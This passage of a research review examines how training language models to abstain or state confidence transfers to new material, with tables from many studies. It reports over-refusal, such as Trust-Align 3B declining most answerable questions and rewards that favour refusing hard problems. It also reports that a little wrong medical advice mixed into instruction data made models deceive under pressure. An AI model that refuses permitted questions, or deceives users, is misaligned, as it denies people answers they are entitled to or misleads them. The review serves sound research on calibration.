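Accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points, averaged over five sets of answerable problems. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, for example, fell from 90 to 85 percent on GSM8K. The largest losses were on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, where the three Qwen models fell by 7 to 10 points. That set has only 40 problems, so chance probably accounts for part of the drop. Refusals can hardly explain the largest loss, which was in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, because that model had barely learned to decline.

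A 10 percent share of refusals in the training data does not work for every model. A share of 1 percent had almost no effect on any of the four models. The small mathematics model declined only about 15 percent of unanswerable questions at a share of 10 percent, but about 90 percent at a share of 30 percent. Raising the share to half lowered accuracy in three of the models. Accuracy fell from about 55 to 45 percent for Qwen2.5 7B and from 36 to 25 percent for Llama, but stayed between 50 and 53 percent for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

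The break-even calculation for TimeQA shows what the share does to the incentive here too. Let u be the share of unanswerable problems and a the model's accuracy on answerable ones. Under this reward, a model that can't tell the two kinds apart does best by declining everything once

a < u / (1 − u)

This limit is 11 percent when the share is 10 percent, 43 percent when it is 30 percent, and 100 percent when it is 50 percent. With half the problems unanswerable, such a model would refuse every question. Shi and colleagues' models still solved between a quarter and a half of the answerable problems, so they must have learned to recognize many of the unanswerable ones.

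The same reward also encourages a model to decline hard problems, because a needless refusal and a wrong answer both earn 0. A model that solves 70 percent of answerable problems earns more on average by declining once it puts the chance that a problem is unanswerable above 41 percent. The threshold is 63 percent under the reward of Liang and colleagues, which subtracts a point for a needless refusal. For a problem that the model has only a 10 percent chance of solving, the threshold under the reward without that penalty drops to 9 percent.

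Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge and that this ability carries over from mathematics to factual questions. The refusal rates on SelfAware are high, but the researchers used only its unanswerable questions, as in the GeoDe tests, and their accuracy tests cover only mathematics and some physics. A model that declined every question outside those subjects would not lose points on any of these tests. Three of the four models declined more of SelfAware than of the held-out problems from their own training source, whereas models usually do worse on new material. The factual questions may be easier to recognize as unanswerable, or the models may have become cautious about anything that isn't mathematics. The second explanation is plausible because needless refusals on world-knowledge questions rose when Liang and colleagues trained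 with faulty mathematics problems. Testing the same models on SelfAware's answerable questions would show which explanation is right.

### A filter that removed the doubt

The distribution of confidence targets is the counterpart to the share of refusals when a model is trained to state its confidence. Lin and colleagues (2022) trained mostly on low targets and got an underconfident model. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, accidentally ran into the opposite problem.

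Cacioli worked with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google that gave close to maximum confidence for nearly every answer. Cacioli pre-registered the experiment, filing the plan and the rules for judging the outcome before collecting the data. The model answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence target, from 5 percent for none to 95 percent for all ten. Cacioli calls the number of correct answers self-consistency, but it measures accuracy rather than agreement among the answers, so it requires reference answers. Each training example paired the model's most common answer with the target.

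To avoid teaching the model false answers, the plan included a filter that kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, which would have removed the composer question. The model had given ten right answers to 963 of the questions, none to 729, and between one and nine to 308. The filter kept 1,107 questions, and 87 percent of their confidence targets were 95 percent.

The table shows the results on 1,000 held-out TriviaQA questions.

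| Training | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.554 | 57.2% |
| With the filter (pre-registered) | 0.509 | 49.6% |
| Without the filter (added afterwards) | 0.774 | 49.7% |
| Without the filter, targets shuffled among questions | 0.501 | not reported |

With the filter, the model learned to always write a high confidence, and under the pre-registered rules the experiment should have stopped there. Cacioli then removed the filter, which restored the low targets, and the model's confidence began to separate right answers from wrong ones. The model learned nothing about correctness from the shuffled version, which had the same spread of values attached to the wrong questions. Kang and colleagues had found the same for the placement of refusals.

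Accuracy fell by about 7.5 points with or without the filter, so training on the model's own wrong answers doesn't seem to have caused the loss.

The successful run is weaker evidence about spread than the jump in AUROC suggests. About 85 percent of the unfiltered targets were at the extremes, and the trained model gave almost only extreme values, 5 percent on 494 answers and 95 percent on 498. It was right on 22 percent of the first group and 77 percent of the second, so its stated confidence was off by about 17 points at both ends. Cacioli attributes the fall from 0.999, the AUROC of the ten-sample count, to 0.774 to compressing ten samples into one answer. But that count uses the reference answers, so nobody could compute it for a new question. It is fairer to compare 0.774 with the AUROC of the entropy of the model's first answer token (0.701) and of a probe on the middle layer (0.837).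 The positive result also comes from one model and one training run, and Cacioli labels it exploratory.

Held-out TriviaQA questions resemble the training set, so only the 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU test transfer. On these, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616, a little over a third of the gain on trivia. Accuracy also rose, from 54.2 to 77.4 percent, which is suspicious because 2,000 trivia questions can't have taught the model that much about exam subjects. Training also changed the answer format. The original model wrote "Answer: C", while the trained one wrote the letter followed by the text of the option, and Cacioli needed a different program to read each format. The new format may simply let the model use knowledge that it couldn't use in the old one.

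Cacioli argues that the confidence targets must be responsible, because the model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 56.1 percent. But that model mostly wrote long explanations, and the program could read an answer in only 66 of its 498 responses. That score matches 37 correct out of 66, far too few responses to show what the model knows. The AUROC figures for the original and trained models also describe very different sets of right and wrong answers. The MMLU result is therefore weak evidence that the confidence itself transferred.

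### Spreading the targets before reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the spread of values matters because a model learns only from the confidence values it writes during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three open reasoning models stated a confidence below 50 percent in fewer than one response in twenty, even though many of their answers were wrong.

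They show why this persists. Suppose a model chooses among fixed confidence values, writes value i with probability πᵢ, and receives an average reward uᵢ for it. If J is the average reward over all values, then training pushes value i up or down with strength

πᵢ · (uᵢ − J)

Training pushes the model only weakly toward a confidence value it rarely writes, however high that value's reward. On the composer question, the honest confidence is 30 percent. Suppose the model writes 90 percent in 98 of 100 responses and 30 percent in the other two. With the Brier penalty as the reward, the push toward 30 percent is 0.007. If the model wrote the two values equally often, the push would be 0.09, about 13 times as strong.

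Training with the reward of Damani and colleagues lowered calibration error, but the model's confidence still clustered at a few high values. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

Wang and colleagues add a supervised stage, CalibSFT, before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each mathematics problem 50 times, and each response gets the target

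c* = 0.5·q + 0.5·z

where q is the share of the 50 responses that are right and z is 1 if this response is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the composer question were in the set, "Linz" would get 0.65 and "Graz" 0.15. The average over all responses is still 0.3, so the targets stay honest about the question while distinguishing its good answers from its bad ones. On wrong responses, the researchers train the model only on the confidence, so that it doesn't learn to copy the faulty reasoning.

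The model solves many problems either every time or never, so 61 percent of the raw confidence targets were exactly 0 or 1. To spread the targets out, the researchers drew 349 examples for each of 100 confidence values, 34,900 in all. They tested Qwen3 8B, trained only on mathematics, on eight datasets from other areas, most of them factual questions. The table shows averages over these eight datasets. RLCR is the method of Damani and colleagues, and ReDoubt trains confidence after a first run that rewards only correct answers. CoCA, DCPO and C3RL train answers and confidence together, using other rewards.

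| Training | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.469 | 0.452 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.612 | 0.255 | 0.292 |
| RLCR, without / with CalibSFT first | 0.694 / 0.713 | 0.312 / 0.182 | 0.311 / 0.232 |
| ReDoubt, without / with | 0.699 / 0.739 | 0.240 / 0.189 | 0.251 / 0.224 |
| CoCA, without / with | 0.668 / 0.712 | 0.241 / 0.189 | 0.267 / 0.229 |
| DCPO, without / with | 0.681 / 0.728 | 0.324 / 0.173 | 0.329 / 0.217 |
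| C3RL, without / with | 0.622 / 0.630 | 0.480 / 0.174 | 0.455 / 0.239 |

CalibSFT alone cut the calibration error on new subjects nearly in half but made the ranking worse, probably because a balanced set has an average target near 50 percent and the model kept that average on new questions. On GSM8K, where Qwen3 8B gets 95 percent of the problems right, CalibSFT alone raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.31. GSM8K is mathematics, so easier questions were enough to make the model underconfident, even without a change of subject.

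Reinforcement learning after CalibSFT repaired this. On new subjects, all five methods had better ranking and calibration than they did without CalibSFT, and accuracy rose by 1.5 points on average. AUROC, which measures ranking, rose by 3.2 points, about half the 6.6-point gain on mathematics. All five methods also beat the Brier score of a constant 50 percent confidence on new subjects, which none did without CalibSFT, but only by 0.01 to 0.03.

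CalibSFT changes the targets, their spread and the supervision of wrong responses together, so the table shows only their combined effect. Wang and colleagues tested spread alone by repeating the RLCR runs with coarser scales. On new subjects, a scale of ten whole numbers gave an ECE of 0.167, slightly better than the 0.182 from a scale in steps of one percent. With only "low", "medium" and "high", ECE was 0.203. A model needs examples from the whole range, but it doesn't seem to need finely graded ones.

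### Ordinary data that teaches guessing

Developers who train a model to abstain or state a confidence usually also fine-tune it on general instruction data. If that data contains facts the model doesn't know, the account of Kang and colleagues predicts that it will teach the model to guess. For example, LIMA, a small and widely used set of carefully written responses, includes one that cites a 2009 paper on brain cells, which few models would know. A model trained on that response could learn to make up citations.

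Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested this by combining the LIMA instruction data with between 10 and 100 percent of LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers in seven fields including biomedicine and finance. They measured how uncertain the model was about each factual claim in the responses. For each word in a claim, they took the alternatives the model considered likely, excluded those that neither kept nor contradicted the meaning, and computed the share of the remaining probability on those that kept it. The uncertainty is 1 minus the product of these shares. If a training response says that a composer was born in Linz, and the model gives Linz a probability of 0.3 and Graz 0.7, the uncertainty is 0.7.

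UNIT-cut is a version of the data in which the most uncertain quarter of all claims was deleted and a language model rewrote the responses around the rest. If every claim in a response was uncertain, the response became an apology with no information, which is in effect a refusal. As a test, the trained models wrote 500 biographies. The table gives the percentage of claims in the biographies that a fact-checking system confirmed.

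| Model | Instruction data | With 10% of LFRQA | With all of LFRQA | With all of LFRQA, uncertain claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | LFRQA | 56.5 | 50.2 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LFRQA and LIMA | 51.0 | 46.8 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | LFRQA | 41.1 | 49.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | LFRQA and LIMA | 33.5 | 44.6 | 49.9 |

Adding more LFRQA data made Llama less truthful and Qwen more truthful. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because more of the facts in the same data are unfamiliar to a weaker model. Adding LIMA lowered both models' truthfulness scores at every amount of LFRQA. Removing uncertain claims raised the scores in every setting, by up to 21 points, but also made Llama's answers less informative. The content of the ordinary data therefore had a more consistent effect than its amount.

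The researchers also tried keeping the responses whole and adding a closing note that lists the uncertain claims. The models learned to flag claims they were uncertain about in biographies and descriptions of obscure entities, neither of which appeared in training, with a balanced accuracy of 57 to 72 percent, where chance is 50 percent. They reached only 50 to 55 percent at flagging false claims. Yax and colleagues found a similar gap on new topics.

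To study refusals, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on new facts. The three training sets covered fictional contracts, fictional authors, and news from after the models' original training data ended. Before this training, both models reliably said they didn't know when asked about invented creatures or sports. The table gives the percentage of such questions that the models still declined afterwards, as judged by people, with the range over the three training sets.

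| Training method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0 | 0 |
| LoRA | 0–13 | 5–15 |
| R-Tuning | 0–2 | 5–19 |
| Replay: one abstention example for every new fact | 49–81 | 64–78 |
| SEAT | 95–98 | 99–100 |

Training on all weights eliminated abstention. Mixing in as many abstention examples as new facts restored half to four-fifths of it. SEAT needs no abstention examples. It freezes a random 80 percent of the weights and adds a penalty when the model's predictions depart from the original model's on copies of the training examples with the names changed. In the same test, the penalty alone kept 63 percent of the behavior, freezing alone kept 81 percent, and both together kept 95 percent. Shen and colleagues checked that SEAT hadn't made the models refuse everything, and the models still answered 99 percent of well-known factual questions correctly.

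Training on new facts is an extreme case, since every example shows the model answering a question it couldn't have answered before. Many requests in a general instruction set, such as rewriting a paragraph, involve no unfamiliar facts, so a typical instruction set may reduce abstention much less than the complete loss seen with new facts.

### Ordinary data on its own

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed wrong medical advice into Alpaca, a widely used general instruction set, and tested whether the resulting models lied under pressure. When the wrong advice amounted to 1 percent of the Alpaca data, the honesty score of Qwen2.5 7B on one test fell 25 percent below that of the untrained model, and the score of Llama 3.1 8B fell 8 percent below. The wrong advice caused the decline, not the ordinary data. General ability didn't fall, so a developer who checked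 only standard benchmarks would miss the change.

Training on Alpaca alone, the control, seems to have made the models slightly more honest. The share of deceptive responses on a second test fell from 26.9 to 25.7 percent for Llama and from 21.7 to 18.9 percent for Qwen. Llama's rate also fell, to between 22 and 25 percent, after training on correct code, mathematics or medical advice. These differences are small and may be chance, since Llama's lowest rate, 21.1 percent, came from a mixture with 5 percent wrong advice. The test measures whether a model contradicts its beliefs, and a model can stop doing that without getting better at recognizing what it doesn't know.

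None of the experiments described so far varies only the share of ordinary data and measures abstention on new topics, formats or tasks. Wu and colleagues come closest, since they vary the amount of instruction data, but they measure truthfulness. Shen and colleagues measure abstention but use one fixed ratio of abstention examples to new facts. In the experiments of Shi and colleagues, each unanswerable problem replaces an answerable one, so the lower accuracy at high shares of refusals could come from either the added refusals or the loss of ordinary data.

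## How far the tests of transfer can be trusted

Whether a behavior transfers depends on what a study counts as new. The table lists the main studies that trained a model to abstain or to estimate its confidence and then tested it on other material. "Source" in the fourth column means the new questions come from a different data set but require a similar kind of answer.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | What changes | Model size (billion parameters) | Measure |
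|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | addition, subtraction | multiplication, division, questions with several answers | kind of number question | 175 | Brier score, calibration error |
| Kadavath and colleagues | trivia | arithmetic, missing words, Python, word problems | topic and task | 52 | AUROC, Brier score |
| Zhang and colleagues | half the subjects of ParaRel or MMLU; five mixed sets | the other half; HaluEval | topic; source | 3–13 | average precision |
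| Yang and colleagues | TriviaQA | three other sets of short factual questions | source | 13 | refusal rates |
| Kapoor and colleagues | 16 benchmarks | social science, switched format, SelfAware, programming | topic, format and task, tested separately | 7 and up | AUROC, ECE |
| Zhu and colleagues | TriviaQA; MMLU | Natural Questions; ARC | source | 7–8 | right and wrong answers against the original model |
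| Tjandra and colleagues | TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD or BioASQ | the others | source, sometimes topic | 8 | accuracy-engagement distance |
| Ni and colleagues | five sets of factual questions | five more; MMLU | source; topic and format | 7–32 | AUROC, ECE |
| An and Xu | ParaRel | TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SciQ | source | 7–8 | reliability score |
| An and colleagues | TriviaQA | Natural Questions, SciQ, SimpleQA | source, difficulty | 1.7–8 | reliability score |
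| NAVER team | general questions | RefuNQ, SelfAware | source and task | 3 | share of answers marked "I don't know" |
| Steyvers and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, GSM8K, TriviaQA | medical, legal and misconception questions; choosing between questions | topic; task | 70, and GPT-4.1-mini | AUROC, ECE |
| Li and colleagues | HotpotQA | GSM8K, TriviaQA, StrategyQA, TruthfulQA | topic and format | 7–8 | AUROC, ECE |
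| ByteDance team | mathematics | SimpleQA | topic | 4 | AUROC, calibration error, Brier score |
| Zhou and colleagues | TimeQA | HellaSwag, MMLU, SQuAD | topic, sometimes task | 1.5–7 | number of refusals |
| Abstain-R1 team | 12 sets, then mathematics | PopQA, MMLU, Carnatic music, SelfAware | source and topic | 3 | refusal rates |
| Shi and colleagues | mathematics | SelfAware | topic | 1.5–8 | refusal rate |
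| Wang and colleagues | mathematics | eight other sets, mostly factual | topic | 8 | AUROC, ECE, Brier score |
| Cacioli | TriviaQA | MMLU | topic and format | 4 | AUROC |
| Yax and colleagues | exam subjects or arithmetic | held-out topics | topic | 3–14 | correlation |

Six of the twenty studies (Yang et al., Zhu et al., Tjandra et al., Ni et al., An and Xu, and An et al.) trained mostly on short factual questions and tested transfer mostly on other short factual questions. At least five of the six used some test questions based on Wikipedia. Four tested on Natural Questions, which pairs search queries with answers from Wikipedia pages, and most of the questions in Ni et al. come from Wikipedia. A model could do well on all these sets by learning to recognize the names of obscure people and places, so good results on them are weak evidence that honesty would transfer to questions about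 contracts or symptoms.

The studies with larger shifts usually change several things at once. For example, moving a model from mathematics to SimpleQA changes the topic and makes the questions much harder. Kapoor and colleagues isolated the answer format, and Steyvers and colleagues isolated the confidence task, but few others changed one thing at a time. Most of the models have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The measures differ too much to rank the training methods across the whole table.

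### One correction for several overconfident data sets

A model can look better calibrated on new questions without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose it states 90 percent confidence in every answer but gets only 60 percent of its training questions right, and training teaches it to state 60 percent every time. On a new set where it is right half the time, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 40 points to 10. On a set where it is right 95 percent of the time, the same change widens the gap from 5 points to 35.

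Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, show how easily the favorable case arises. They collected answers from five open models of 7 to 31 billion parameters to questions from MMLU, SQuAD 2.0 (a version of SQuAD with unanswerable questions) and TruthfulQA. They gave each answer a confidence μ in one of three ways, using how confident it sounded to a panel of three language models, the probability of its words, or the agreement among 20 sampled answers. They then fitted a correction with two constants, w and b, to graded answers from one data set:

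μ′ = σ(w · ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + b)

Another language model rewrote each answer with hedges, such as "probably", to match the corrected confidence μ′.

On average across the models, the correction lowered calibration error for every pairing of source and target. Sometimes a correction from another data set worked better than the target's own. With word probabilities, the correction from SQuAD 2.0 cut the error on TruthfulQA from 0.37 to 0.14, while TruthfulQA's own correction cut it only to 0.21. Yeh and colleagues traced this to shared overconfidence. Average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 5 to 36 points on all three data sets with all three signals, so a downward correction from any one data set helped on the others. The more the source and target differed in overconfidence, the better the target's own correction tended to do by comparison.

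When w is positive, this formula keeps the answers in the same order, so it cannot improve ranking. When the signal was how confident the answers sounded, a correction fitted and tested on SQuAD 2.0 removed 43 percent of the calibration error, but the AUROC was 0.50 before the rewriting and 0.49 after.

Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used three sets of short factual questions in a second study, *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. They trained a small network to turn a single confidence score into a probability that an answer is right. They did this for ten kinds of score, including word probabilities, semantic entropy and stated confidence. The table gives ECE and AUROC in percent, averaged over the ten scores, for Ministral 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

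| Network trained on | TriviaQA: ECE / AUROC | SciQ: ECE / AUROC | PopQA: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | 27.1 / 70.2 | 33.1 / 64.4 | 35.3 / 77.2 |
| TriviaQA | 9.6 / 73.4 | 13.3 / 69.4 | 26.0 / 77.4 |
| SciQ | 12.6 / 71.4 | 6.5 / 69.9 | 16.7 / 71.1 |
| PopQA | 20.6 / 70.4 | 18.8 / 64.1 | 13.8 / 79.8 |

Calibration improved in all six transfers. It carried over well between TriviaQA and SciQ but less well to or from PopQA, which Srey and colleagues attribute to PopQA's many obscure entities. The ranking of answers barely improved, by 0.2 points on average. The network trained on SciQ halved the ECE on PopQA but lowered AUROC by 6 points. Unlike Yeh and colleagues' formula, a network can distort or reverse a score, so a relationship it learns on one data set can put answers in the wrong order on another.

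The same study gives stronger evidence that a fall in ECE can mean little. When the researchers deliberately corrupted half of the SciQ correctness labels, ECE still fell by 22 points, compared with 27 points for clean labels, while AUROC dropped by 15 points. On TriviaQA, ECE fell more with half the labels corrupted (23 points) than with clean labels (17 points). If corrupting a label means flipping it, flipping half of them leaves no information about correctness, and the network can only learn to report a confidence near 50 percent. For a model that is right about half the time, that is enough to remove most of the ECE.

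Both groups fitted a correction to a model's scores without changing the model. Fine-tuning can also lower ECE without raising AUROC. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on evenly spread confidence targets, its ECE on new subjects fell by nearly half, but its AUROC fell too. A rise in AUROC on new questions is therefore better evidence of transfer than a fall in ECE, because lowering every confidence by the same rule can't raise AUROC.

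### Changing only the prompt

AUROC has a weakness of its own, because the prompt can change which answers a model seems most confident about. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, showed this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets (TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and part of MMLU), for 20 combinations in all. Each model wrote a short answer to each question and stated its confidence. They then kept the question, answer, stated confidence and correctness label fixed, varied the prompt, and measured the probability that the model assigned to the words of the answer.

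The average word probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and the chance that it was correct. The probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question, and they were too high after the original prompt in all 20 combinations. Their AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, so the prompt also changed the order of the answers. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, so a researcher using the bare question would conclude that it ranks answers better than word probabilities do, while one using the original prompt would conclude that it ranks them worse.

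Counting only differences clearly larger than sampling error, the better signal switched in 8 of the 20 combinations on ECE and in 8 on AUROC, though not necessarily the same 8. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. Asking only for a short answer, with no mention of confidence, reversed the average comparison on AUROC.

The result most relevant to transfer is in an appendix. Kim and Kang fitted a correction to the word probabilities measured after one prompt, then applied it to the probabilities for the same answers after the other prompt. The topic, format and task stayed the same, but the Brier score got worse in all 20 combinations. With the more flexible of their two fitting methods, it rose from between 0.17 and 0.20 to about 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 that always stating 50 percent would have scored.

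Transfer tests often change the prompt along with the data set, so a drop in performance that looks like a failure to transfer across topics could come from the new wording. Comparisons with a baseline can have the same problem. In the studies by Yax and colleagues and by Cacioli, the method of reading the model's confidence or answer differed before and after training, so the measured change could come from the method.

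It is unclear how much of this applies to trained models. Kim and Kang trained no models, and the large shifts are in word probabilities, whereas many studies in the table use a confidence that the model writes. The shift was also much smaller in four of the five models when they chose among lettered options. But written confidence is also sensitive to wording. When the researchers supplied an answer and asked the model to rate it, the reference spelling of a correct TriviaQA answer got 0.11 more confidence on average than another accepted spelling. Across all four sets, a correct answer got only 0.06 more than a wrong answer from another model. A model that rates supplied answers may therefore be responding partly to how an answer looks.

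### More refusals, fewer answers

Refusal rates can mislead in a simpler way when every test question is unanswerable, as in the SelfAware test of Shi and colleagues. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measured refusals on a new subject, using 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The system looks up passages in a copy of the game's wiki from March 31, 2025, and the model can use those passages as well as what it already knows. The unanswerable questions are about features that the wiki documented only later. One is about how many armor points copper horse armor provides, but the passages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond.

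A correct abstention has to acknowledge that the information is missing. One model instead answered that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and so provided zero points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and don't count it as abstention, because the game may have added the item after the model's documents were written.

Thakur and colleagues tested three models that other groups had fine-tuned to abstain. One was Trust-Align 3B, which started from Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. Training raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 35.7 to 89.3 percent, but the trained model attempted only 43.6 percent of the answerable ones. The table compares Trust-Align 3B with four models that Thakur and colleagues did not select for abstention training. The last column is the second column minus the third, so a model that declined questions at random would score zero.

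| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 56.4% | 32.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.7% | 2.7% | 48.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 7.9% | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 87.7% | 21.3% | 66.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, thinking off | 83.3% | 4.3% | 79.0 |

Gemma 4 31B also checked the benchmark's questions before the test, which may favor it. Even so, the two models similar in size to the Trust-Align model are better at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Before its abstention training, the Trust-Align model declined 35.7% of unanswerable questions, so the gap between its decline rates on unanswerable and answerable questions can't have been above 35.7 points. The training may therefore have added nothing to its ability to tell them apart.

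Part of the extra caution could come from a learned rule to answer only from the supplied passages. Trust-Align is meant for systems that should follow that rule, but this benchmark also lets a model use its own knowledge. This difference can explain only a little of the over-refusal, because the search returned the passage containing the answer for 91 percent of the answerable questions.

The other two fine-tuned models, Trust-Align 7B and Abstain-R1, also declined more questions of both kinds. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the training moved all three models along the trade-off between abstaining and answering but did not improve on it. They place the models on or near the frontier, meaning the best trade-off that the other systems reached. This is a weak result, since a model that refused every question would also lie on that frontier.

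Most transfer tests use short, bare questions, which may overstate how often a model abstains when a user adds ordinary detail. Each of the benchmark's *Minecraft* questions opens with a brief scene, such as a player riding across the plains, which tends to bring up familiar passages that are insufficient to answer the question. Without the scene, ten models declined an average of 57.4 percent of the unanswerable questions, up from 50.9 percent, and all ten improved.

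### Reasoning and newer models

AbstentionBench (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a wider test. Its unanswerable questions come without documents, and some of its questions have answers that changed after the models' training data ended. Its main finding is that fine-tuning for reasoning makes models abstain less, which matters here because many of the trained models in the table answer without reasoning first.

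Thakur and colleagues found a related pattern in 13 newer models by testing each with reasoning on and off. Without documents, reasoning lowered correct abstention by 14 points on average. The fall was statistically significant for eight models, and no model showed a significant rise. A little over half of the lost abstentions became premise denials, and the rest became attempted answers. With documents, the average effect was close to zero, and five of the six Qwen3 models abstained more often with reasoning on. The finding about reasoning also changes if premise denials count as abstentions, so a study that accepts any kind of refusal could reach a different conclusion from the same responses.

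Across 27 models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the rate of correct abstention was not significantly associated with release date. Among the 20 open models, it was not significantly associated with size either, although larger models answered more questions correctly. These comparisons can't show what training data would help, because Thakur and colleagues did not control how the developers trained the models.

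A developer could answer that question by training a frontier model with and without abstention examples and testing both versions on new material. No developer appears to have published such a comparison in 2026. The evidence on training data still comes mainly from small open models. The largest model of known size in the table, GPT-3, dates from 2020.
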